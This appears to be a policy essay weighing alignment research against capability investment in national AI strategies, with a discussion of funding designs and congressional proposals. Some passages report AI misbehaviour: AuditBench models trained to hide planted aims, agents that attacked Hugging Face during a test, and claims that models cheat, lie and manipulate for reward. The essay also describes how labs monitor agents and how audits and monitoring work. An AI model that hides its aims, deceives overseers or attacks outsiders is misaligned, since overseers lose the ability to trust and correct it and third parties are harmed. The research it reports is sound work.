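# Alignment research in national AI strategy: does it get enough weight against capability investment?

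## What alignment research is and how a national AI strategy can weigh it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it takes place inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A national AI strategy consists of a government's stated goals for AI and the budgets, institutions and rules that carry them out. These strategies affect, sometimes unintentionally, how much money, computing power and attention alignment research gets compared with work on building more capable AI. People disagree about whether the present balance is right, partly over facts and partly because "alignment", "safety" and "enough weight" each have more than one common meaning.

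### Alignment, safety and capability

Definitions of alignment differ mostly on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and leaves open whether those humans are developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The British government defines it more narrowly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, as steering advanced systems to act as intended, without unintentional or harmful behaviours. The narrower sense is closer to labs' daily work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour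 rather than on goals or values.

Safety research is broader than alignment research, partly because a model that does exactly what a malicious user wants is still dangerous. It includes alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against misuse, and work on robustness (safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks). Some people define it even more broadly. The Singapore agenda has a branch on "societal resilience", which includes measures such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

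HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists under the heading "AI Security" both new money for the AI Security Institute, which studies the models themselves, and a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab may well be worth funding, but money spent on it does not fund alignment research.

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. The definition has changed little since Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, described the aim as systems that solve a wider range of problems more effectively and efficiently. The essay *Defining alignment research* counts most machine-learning research as neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. Some projects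 plausibly belong to both categories.

### What the labs do in practice

Practical alignment research works on existing models. The most familiar kind is training on human preferences. People rate or compare a model's answers, and researchers turn these judgments into a reward signal and use it to train the model to give the kind of answers people preferred.

A lab can also start from written principles. Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models and explains why. Claude uses the document to write conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train future versions of Claude on this material.

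Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in a particular test lowered the rate of bad behaviour on that test, but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve alignment beyond the situations in the test. Although these are a company's findings about its own models, they are a useful warning that a test score alone can make a training method look more effective than it is.

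Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model's inner workings. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers try to read. An "activation oracle", for instance, takes activations as input and returns a description in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, covers attempts to have language models choose and run such tools without a human operator, for example to test whether another model's activations reveal information about gender. The survey reports that activation oracles have not so far given these automated investigators clear gains.

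Auditing means searching a model for aims or behaviours that it does not disclose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), a team largely from Anthropic and its fellows programme, built a set of models on which to practise auditing. They planted one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each copy of an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and used two methods to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models.

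An investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Ordinary chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, and to more than 80% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. Interpretability tools helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools, and a tool meant to steer the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

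I would not read too much into the exact percentages, because the researchers planted the behaviours and so knew the right answers, which nobody does when an aim arises by accident in training.

Some work is too long or too difficult for people to check, so they cannot usefully rate it. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One response is to monitor the intermediate steps, or "chain of thought", that reasoning models write out before they reply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Another response is to have AI systems check the work of AI systems. Casper and Mindermann write that frontier developers increasingly do this internally, even for safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may then struggle to understand the checking system. Their agenda includes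 verifying such overseers as an open research problem.

Monitoring extends oversight to agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its own coding agents. After a session ends, a monitor built with the GPT-5.4 Thinking model checks the agent's tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that departs from the user's intent or from company rules, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. Because the review happens after the session, it can reveal a pattern of bad conduct but cannot prevent the first instance.

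### Which levers reach inside a lab

A national AI strategy affects research only through grants, public institutes, public compute, procurement, tax and regulation. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a compilation of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, tracks which countries have published strategies, but cautions that the results show policy intent rather than actual progress.

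Grants mostly reach people outside the labs. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives about 60 projects funding, access to computing infrastructure and mentoring from the institute's scientists. Its supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. Such grants may produce methods that the labs adopt, but they don't change which projects each lab chooses to pursue.

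The AI Security Institute, a public body, tests new AI systems and develops technical standards, which brings public employees into contact with the labs' models. But an institute without legal powers needs a lab's consent to access its models, and the lab decides what to do about the findings.

Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. Alignment researchers at universities could use these clusters for experiments, but without rules on who gets time on them, the clusters serve capability research equally well. Private owners also hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

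Procurement can influence what a lab does to the extent that the lab wants the contract. A government could refuse to buy a model unless the supplier produced the results of an independent audit. It can also buy research directly, and the British package of October 2026 puts more money into a procurement scheme that covers AI security and assurance alongside health and care. But procurement need not have anything to do with safety. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) summarises joint procurement in the Dutch strategy as a way for public bodies to share development costs.

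A research tax credit lowers the cost of a lab's own work without officials having to choose projects. For the same reason, it does little to change the balance between capability and alignment research, since a general credit supports both in proportion to what the company already spends. A higher rate for alignment research would require the tax authority to decide which work qualifies.

Regulation is the only one of these levers that can compel a lab that wants nothing from the government. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose AI models to make certain disclosures and, if a model poses systemic risk, to assess and mitigate those risks. Rules like these create demand for tests and safeguards, but they do not set how many researchers a lab assigns to alignment.

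The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals more directly with how a lab is organised internally. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, it calls for each company to keep internal controls and its own safety team, let outsiders audit or evaluate its systems, and have a board committee check that problems get fixed. It is also voluntary and creates no enforceable federal requirements.

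### Three meanings of "enough weight"

People who say that alignment research gets too little weight may mean its share of money or compute. Casper and Mindermann use this sense when they write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. The share depends heavily on whether it is measured against public or total national investment. Stanford HAI puts US public investment in AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion in total for 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 alone. A large share of the public budget can therefore be a very small share of the national total.

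Weight can also mean rank among stated goals. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* gives global dominance in AI as the aim and names three pillars, which are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. Alignment is not among the headings. The Dutch strategy puts responsible development of AI first, but a government can rank a goal highly without committing money to it. The Dutch government has earmarked money for a European project on AI technology and infrastructure, while it is still looking into whether to set up a safety institute.

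Finally, weight can mean influence on what gets built and released, such as whether a bad audit result delays a launch or changes how a lab trains its next model. Budgets and lists of goals don't show whether research has this influence. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If they are right, more research funding could leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

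The weight a country gives alignment research can look very different when measured by share of the budget, rank among the strategy's goals, or influence on what AI labs release. Suppose a country has two frontier labs, and its government gives a third of the public AI research budget to alignment research, all of it in university grants. The national strategy has six goals and lists alignment under the sixth. No law or contract requires the labs to consider the results. Alignment research then has a large share of the public budget but a low rank, and almost no influence on what the labs release. If the labs spend fifty times as much on AI research as the government does, and none of it on alignment, alignment's share of the national total is less than 1%.

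If the government cancelled the grants and banned by law the release of any model until an independent auditor had searched it for hidden aims, the public share would drop to zero while the government's influence would rise sharply. How much good this did would depend on whether the auditors had methods that worked, and the cancelled grants were one possible source of such methods.

### Three positions

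One group wants governments to fund safety research as a separate national priority. They argue that it is a public good, which private companies undersupply because others can benefit without paying. A second group sees no need for a separate priority, since labs already have commercial reasons to make their models do what customers want, and public money may do more good elsewhere. A third thinks the labs' own alignment research is the wrong thing to support, because it can also make models more capable. This group would rather see independent work or "pacing", which means deliberately slowing development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. A larger grant budget might satisfy much of the first group, but it would not address the third group's objection to what the labs build with the results.

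## The case for funding safety research as a national priority of its own

People began asking governments to pay for safety research when very little of it existed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a field that ran mainly on charitable donations, and whose author did the work on a pension. The book calls public funding the obvious next step. Frontier labs now employ safety researchers of their own, so anyone who wants a separate public budget has to explain what it would add. The usual argument has five premises:

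1. Safety knowledge is a public good, so companies supply too little of it.
2. If an advanced system fails badly, most of the harm falls on people outside the lab that built it.
3. Private investors already pay for capability research, so public money adds less there.
4. Some research has to come from people with no stake in selling the model.
5. Safety knowledge takes years to build, so the work must start well before the danger arrives.

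Advocates conclude that governments should reserve money for safety research, so that it doesn't have to compete with every other AI project.

### How well the premises hold up

Suppose a method for finding hidden aims in models would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of five labs. It would be worth $50 million to the labs together, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. Benefits to the public make the project more worthwhile, but they don't appear in any lab's accounts.

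Companies have more reason to fund some kinds of safety research than others. According to a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, companies will fix failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service. They are less likely to study how models acquire unexpected abilities, because the work is expensive and brings in little money in the short term. They may also neglect the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable. The premise that safety research is a public good is therefore fairly strong for fundamental research and weak for the training that makes a product pleasant to use.

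A lab can keep a discovery secret. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accounts for this by recommending federal money for research that companies lack a commercial reason to prioritise or publish. A public programme would need to require publication to solve the secrecy problem. The Federation's plan is rather weak on this point, because companies in its proposed research consortium would keep full commercial rights, while the government would get unlimited rights for its own purposes. Companies may not join without such terms, but the terms could leave developers outside the consortium without free use of the results.

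Events in 2026 support the premise about harm to outsiders. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how the agents' developer tested them.

But harm to outsiders is also an argument for liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A lab that expected to pay for all the damage would have good reason to spend more on preventing it. Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It also gives a lab no reason to fund research that mainly protects its rivals' customers. So harm to outsiders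 does not justify a research budget by itself, but it does when combined with the public-good problem.

The premise about private money is true but doesn't prove much. CNAS puts US private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024 and still calls it insufficient, because commercial incentives leave some kinds of research underfunded. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Publication counts miss labs' unpublished work, and the investment figure covers far more than capability research. Even with perfect figures, a large gap would not show that there are good safety projects for more money to fund. Private neglect is also an argument for funding many other things, including biotechnology research and general computing resources for universities, which are both on the CNAS list.

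Independence matters most when someone has to report bad news about a product. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) uses government testing of facial recognition as a model. Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so buyers can compare products without relying on the sellers' figures. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, similarly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that publicly available tricks could get round the model's safeguards.

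One can support a public testing institute without believing that AI might destroy humanity. Brookings proposes such an institute while dismissing that risk as speculative and distracting. But the kind of institute Brookings proposes might never check AI models for hidden aims.

A public body that is independent of companies can still be subject to political influence. The American institute, known for about a year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White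 House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

University researchers are more independent of the White House and of the labs' commercial interests, though they often need a lab's permission to work on its best models. Independence also matters less for inventing methods than for testing products, because other people can check whether a lab's published training method works.

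Part of the argument for starting early is that the work takes a long time to set up. A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an enlarged institute with a facility secure enough to hold companies' model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The memo, from about mid-2025, gives a schedule of more than 18 months, so work had to begin at once for the institute to be fully running by early 2027. Since the centre still had $10 million a year in November 2026, that date looks out of reach.

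*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's working paper, gives a theoretical reason for starting early. Gan models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers over 18 months of very rapid progress. He assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, if safety research gets 5% of the compute throughout. In the model, raising the safety share to a steady 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the probability to about 58%. Using more of the extra compute near the beginning lowers it to 51%, with the same total loss to customers.

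In the model, early research is more valuable because the knowledge it produces reduces the danger from every later system. Real methods may not stay useful for as long, since a technique for interpreting one generation of AI systems might reveal little about the next.

Short timelines also weaken the case for some of the usual proposals. Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish too late, and quick grants to experienced researchers would do more good than fellowships. Fellowships make more sense if progress is slower. CNAS still recommends giving extra weight to the fast case, arguing that research that anticipates rapid progress is most valuable in the scenarios where AI changes the most.

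Even if all five premises hold, they support public funding in general, which a government could provide from an ordinary AI research budget. The reasons for a separate budget are mainly political. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Senator Chuck Schumer's nine closed forums on AI led to a report that emphasised new funding for AI initiatives and contained little about guardrails. A reserved budget gives safety some protection against being neglected in this way, but officials cannot easily move the money when a better use turns up.

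### A third of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues made the best-known demand for a specific amount in *Science* in May 2024, asking major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. TIME reported the same demand in October 2023, when 24 experts released an earlier version of the paper.

The paper justifies the one-third figure in one sentence, citing the size of the stakes and saying that a third would be comparable to what funders spend on capabilities. It doesn't estimate what solving the problems would cost or what the money would achieve. The comparison with capability spending is also loose. If a company spent a third on safety and the rest on capability research, capability would still get twice as much. The two would be equal only if another third went to research that was neither,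 which is possible, since much machine-learning research arguably is neither.

The one-third target covers a lot besides alignment. The paper's list includes interpretability and oversight, but also reducing bias, detecting influence operations and defending against biological risks, so a ministry could reach the target without funding any alignment projects. Co-author Jan Brauner said in a 2024 University of Oxford press release that the AI world treated safety and ethics "as an afterthought". That explains why the authors wanted a large shift, but not why they chose one-third.

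One natural objection is that any fixed fraction is arbitrary. The amount of safety research worth doing depends on how dangerous the systems are, how promising the projects are and how many people can do them well, none of which has to rise or fall with capability spending. If capability budgets double, a fixed share doubles the safety budget even if there aren't twice as many good projects.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what a third might involve. The lab in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, so safety gets about 9% of research compute. To reach a third without slowing capability research, safety would need 25% of all compute, leaving 25% for customers. Under Gan's formula, in which the value of service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, customers would get about a quarter less value during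 the period. The probability of catastrophe would fall from the assumed 75% to between 41% and 58%.

In the model, moving compute from customers to safety keeps reducing the risk, with no threshold at one third, but customers lose more and more service. The best share therefore depends on how much service a government is willing to give up. Cost-benefit studies, including those by RAND and the economist Charles Jones, try to work out an acceptable cost directly, but they also depend on estimates of the risk.

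In Gan's model, not knowing how well safety research works is a poor reason for a government to delay setting its share of compute, and the overlap with capability research is a much better one. Gan has a regulator choose a constant division of compute before learning which of 13 sets of assumptions is true. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the choice does at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best one available to a regulator who knew the answer. When safety work does improve capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points at Gan's main budget.

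These simulations model one lab with one regulator, and their results concern compute, while a grant budget mostly pays people. A sudden increase to a third could easily require more good researchers than are available. A company could also meet a required share by relabelling work on product reliability as safety research.

I think the objection is a good reason to reject the figure of a third, but not to reject a minimum share. Nobody calculated the current share either, and a minimum is easy to state and hard to cut without anyone noticing. A government could start with a much smaller minimum and revise it. The Federation's memo on assurance research suggests that federal agencies could redirect 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance. That range has no stronger theoretical basis than a third, but agencies could begin under their existing powers.

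### What the 2025 and 2026 proposals ask for

Most other proposals name an institution and a sum instead of a share. The largest recurring sum to reach a draft bill in Congress is in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the draft as appropriating $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop describes the money as authorised, which would mean Congress must still provide the funds in a separate decision.

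| Proposal | Sum | Recipient | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Safety and ethical-use research | Company budgets, grants, prizes, purchase commitments |
| Brookings, March 2025 | None named | US AI Safety Institute | Permanent legal status and adequate funding |
| CNAS, June 2025 | None named | Federal research agencies | Federal research programmes |
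| Federation of American Scientists, assurance research, 2025 | About $40 million a year for a fellowship and its grants | Early-career researchers and small projects | Fellowships and fast grants, alongside a consortium with no stated sum |
| Federation of American Scientists, enlarged institute, 2025 | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | CAISI | Multi-year appropriation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | CAISI | Act of Congress |

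The two proposals would give the institute similar sums, but for different work. The Federation would put 40–60% of the enlarged institute's staff on technical research, including alignment and interpretability. FedScoop reports that the centre in the House draft would write voluntary guidelines and standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. It could therefore receive ten times its present budget and still do very little alignment research.

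### Four designs and their effects inside a lab

A ring-fenced programme reserves money for safety research and distributes it through existing funders. The Federation's version is a consortium led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies would contribute access to models, computing credits and engineers in return for early access to the results. NSF could also use fast grants. The memo cites an earlier NSF fast-grant scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. Britain's Alignment Project already works somewhat like this.

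Such a programme would let outside researchers work with the labs' models. But like other grants, it would leave staff and compute under the control of lab managers, who might even cut projects the government had started paying for.

The effect of a fixed share depends heavily on who must meet it. A rule for public funders would leave the labs' own budgets alone, while a rule for companies would directly move resources inside the lab, which few other research policies can do. There are loose precedents. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, and that the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, proposes a minimum compute share for transparent safety research. Inspectors can measure a lab's compute use fairly well, but it is harder for them to tell whether an experiment is safety research.

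A mission agency chooses a technical result and pays whoever can achieve it. The Federation suggests that DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, could run the riskier programmes. It recommends advance market commitments for problems with clear milestones, such as building a secure environment for large training runs. Under such a commitment, a government promises to buy a product that meets a specification. This would give a lab a commercial reason to put engineers on work its ordinary customers don't ask for.

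This approach suits security better than alignment. A buyer can specify how well a computing cluster must resist attack, but nobody knows how to write a reliable test that a model has no hidden aims. Success on a benchmark of planted behaviours, such as AuditBench, would not be enough.

The expanded institute that the Federation proposes would recruit 80–150 technical staff and could run certain evaluations itself on a cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the institute could study a frontier model but not train one. Its director could warn the president directly about serious risks.

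Like existing institutes, the proposed institute would need a lab's consent to see model weights unless it had the legal power to require access. The Federation asks the White House to study whether the government needs new powers over access to models, but does not make creating the institute conditional on them.

### Support in Congress since October 2026

Political support for AI safety has grown quickly, but so far it has gone mainly to regulation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November, and members of Congress have formed a bipartisan caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan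 caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

The AI safety legislation outlined by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier labs (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself", which is close to the independence premise. Senator Adam Schiff had made a similar point in September, when he called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

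By early December there were three substantial bills. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, while Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Neither the comparison of the bills nor the announcement from Jacobs's office mentions a sum for research.

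These bills accept much of the case for public involvement without adopting its main recommendation. They would also increase the need for the missing research, because an evaluator inside a lab needs a way to detect aims that a model conceals, and the tools in AuditBench were far from reliable at this.

Research funding may be easier to get through Congress than regulation. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that President Trump can veto a standalone AI bill, and that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin suggests using must-pass legislation instead. Funding for safety research would fit into an annual spending bill, and the Federation has already asked Congress to use the bill that funds the Commerce Department and science agencies to speed up research grants.

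## The case against a separate national priority for safety research

A country can fund plenty of safety research without making it a separate goal in its national strategy. Most opponents of a separate priority don't object to the research itself. They think the labs will pay for it, or that it can compete with everything else for public money, and that a separate goal would add little. Someone can also want Congress to regulate AI and still think a reserved research budget is a mistake.

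Opponents of a separate priority base their case on what customers want, how engineers learn, what kind of danger AI poses and how well officials choose research projects. American policy is close to their position, although it includes more alignment-related research than the headings of its strategy suggest.

### Customers already pay for alignment

A badly aligned model normally harms its buyer first, so the buyer has a reason to pay for a better one and the lab has a reason to build it. An insurance company that buys an AI agent to handle claims, for example, loses money whenever the agent ignores its instructions, and it can switch to another supplier. This makes alignment different from a problem like pollution, where the victims are usually not the customers.

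The executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 took a similar position. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict more generally that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth a business's money.

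Public funding for alignment research might simply replace private funding. Suppose a lab plans to spend $200 million on alignment research, and the government pays for $50 million of the same work. The lab could then cut its own spending to $150 million and put the other $50 million into capability research. The government would have a new safety budget, but the total amount of alignment research would stay the same.

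How much customers care about reliability depends on who they are, according to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so a lab that sells to them has good reason to make its models dependable. Consumers know less about what they are buying, and other people may bear some of the harm. When a lab uses a model for its own work, there is no outside customer to complain, and governments may struggle to find out what goes wrong.

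Even a careful business customer won't notice a failure that is rare enough. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100 million tasks. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a month would expect to wait more than 800 years to see this, so it has little reason to pay for a fix. If 1,000 companies use the model at that rate, a disaster happens about every ten months.

Customers can also reward the wrong thing. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When researchers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano helped invent training on human preferences and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. If he is right, a lab under commercial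 pressure could choose a model that hides its mistakes over one that makes a few visible ones.

CNAS's main response to weak incentives is to strengthen them through more disclosure by AI companies, clearer legal liability, support for AI insurance and stricter government purchasing. These measures would cost the taxpayer less than a large research programme and would make labs spend their own money. But an insurer cannot set a sensible premium for hidden aims without some way to detect them, so the CNAS approach also needs someone to fund detection research.

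The commercial argument is therefore strong for everyday reliability and much weaker for failures that are rare, concealed or confined to the lab. Labs do sometimes put safety ahead of sales. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. But CNAS describes the safeguards labs build into their models as discretionary, and a company can reverse a voluntary decision when its finances or competitors change.

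### Learning from products in use

Mark Zuckerberg has argued that devoting most of a lab's compute to serving people, instead of racing towards self-improving AI, is one of the surest paths to safety. Joel Thayer cites this argument approvingly in Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) and proposes that each frontier developer commit at least 75% of its compute to outside users.

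There is a good engineering argument against making safety research a separate priority. Millions of people will use a model in ways that no tester thought of, and engineers can fix the problems that turn up. Safety and product work can also overlap closely. Training on human preferences made models follow instructions better and helped make ChatGPT possible, so an official who had to file that work under either "safety" or "products" would have had to choose more or less arbitrarily.

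A separate budget line could make safety research worse if it funded people who never see a model in use. Product engineers might also start to treat safety as another department's job.

But a government could pay for alignment researchers to work alongside a product team and study its records of real failures, and still report the expense on a separate budget line. This would be harder to arrange than a university grant, because the lab would have to let the researchers in.

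Learning from mistakes also requires that people notice them and can recover from them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so waiting for customers to report problems would not have helped. Some research also has no product to learn from and probably no customer who would ask for it. For example, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano now leads, is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

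Thayer's 75% rule could also reduce safety research. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their compute to run models for users, and treats the rest as part of a race towards self-improvement. The rest presumably also includes safety research. If the rule cut this remainder from 60% of total compute to 25%, and safety research kept its present share of the remainder, safety research would lose more than half of its compute. Preventing this would require an exemption for safety work, which would bring back the separate category that this argument was supposed to avoid.

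### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and reorganise around them. CNAS, citing their later essay *AGI is Not a Milestone*, writes that a system could match people across most cognitive tasks without transforming the economy if bottlenecks slowed its adoption.

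"AI as Normal Technology" argues that slow adoption helps safety because it gives people time to find faults. The paper expects a system that badly misreads its goals to fail early, since it has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. It also doubts that developers can prevent most misuse by changing the model. A model that helps to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a sender who is advertising a product from one who is trying to steal a password, but email filters can still help to prevent the theft.

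They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. Resilience works against many causes of harm at once. The ability to restore records quickly helps a hospital whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or an out-of-control AI agent, while alignment research helps only with the agent.

This argument is stronger against research on hypothetical future systems than against practical alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor describe deception by AI models as an important engineering problem for developers to address during development and use. They also want governments to fund research on AI risks, especially how people actually misuse these systems.

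Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that governments need to keep better track of what the industry is doing. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how soon the most dangerous systems might arrive, which affects how urgently alignment needs funding.

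Christiano gives the most direct reply. He expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, which would leave little time to test AI in minor jobs first. He also thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That is one expert's judgement, and he hopes people will be more careful.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the idea that systems must earn trust before they gain access to anything important, because nobody had decided to trust those agents with another company's computers. Christiano says the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. But one can also see the attack as a failure of computer security, which resilience spending is meant to improve.

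A government can be fairly confident in the normal-technology view and still have reason to fund alignment research. Suppose a dollar spent on resilience prevents $3 of harm whichever view is right, while a dollar spent on alignment research prevents only $1 if AI is a normal technology. A government that is 90% confident in the normal-technology view should still prefer alignment research if each dollar would prevent more than $21 of harm if that view is wrong. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. The first projects in each field are likely to be the best, so a sensible government would probably fund some of both.

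### Choosing projects from a government office

Officials who fund a vaccine can judge it by counting infections in a trial. They can't judge alignment research in a similar way, because nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI has hidden aims. A funding agency may therefore end up paying for whatever is fashionable or whatever its political superiors like. Thayer, writing in Townhall, also complains that government agencies move at a "glacial pace" compared with AI. He is talking about regulation, but a grant that took a year to award would also lag behind the technology.

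America's AI Action Plan, the national strategy the Trump administration published in July 2025, contains a good example of political influence. Under the plan, CAISI is to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). This may be worth knowing, but it has little to do with whether a model does what its developers and users intend. NIST is also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Another administration could easily give the same staff different priorities.

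Governments can also be unsteady funders. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan points out that the administration relies on the NSF to invest in interpretable AI while gutting the agency. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) says two more White House documents could disrupt how federal money is divided among scientists and projects. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not make it public.

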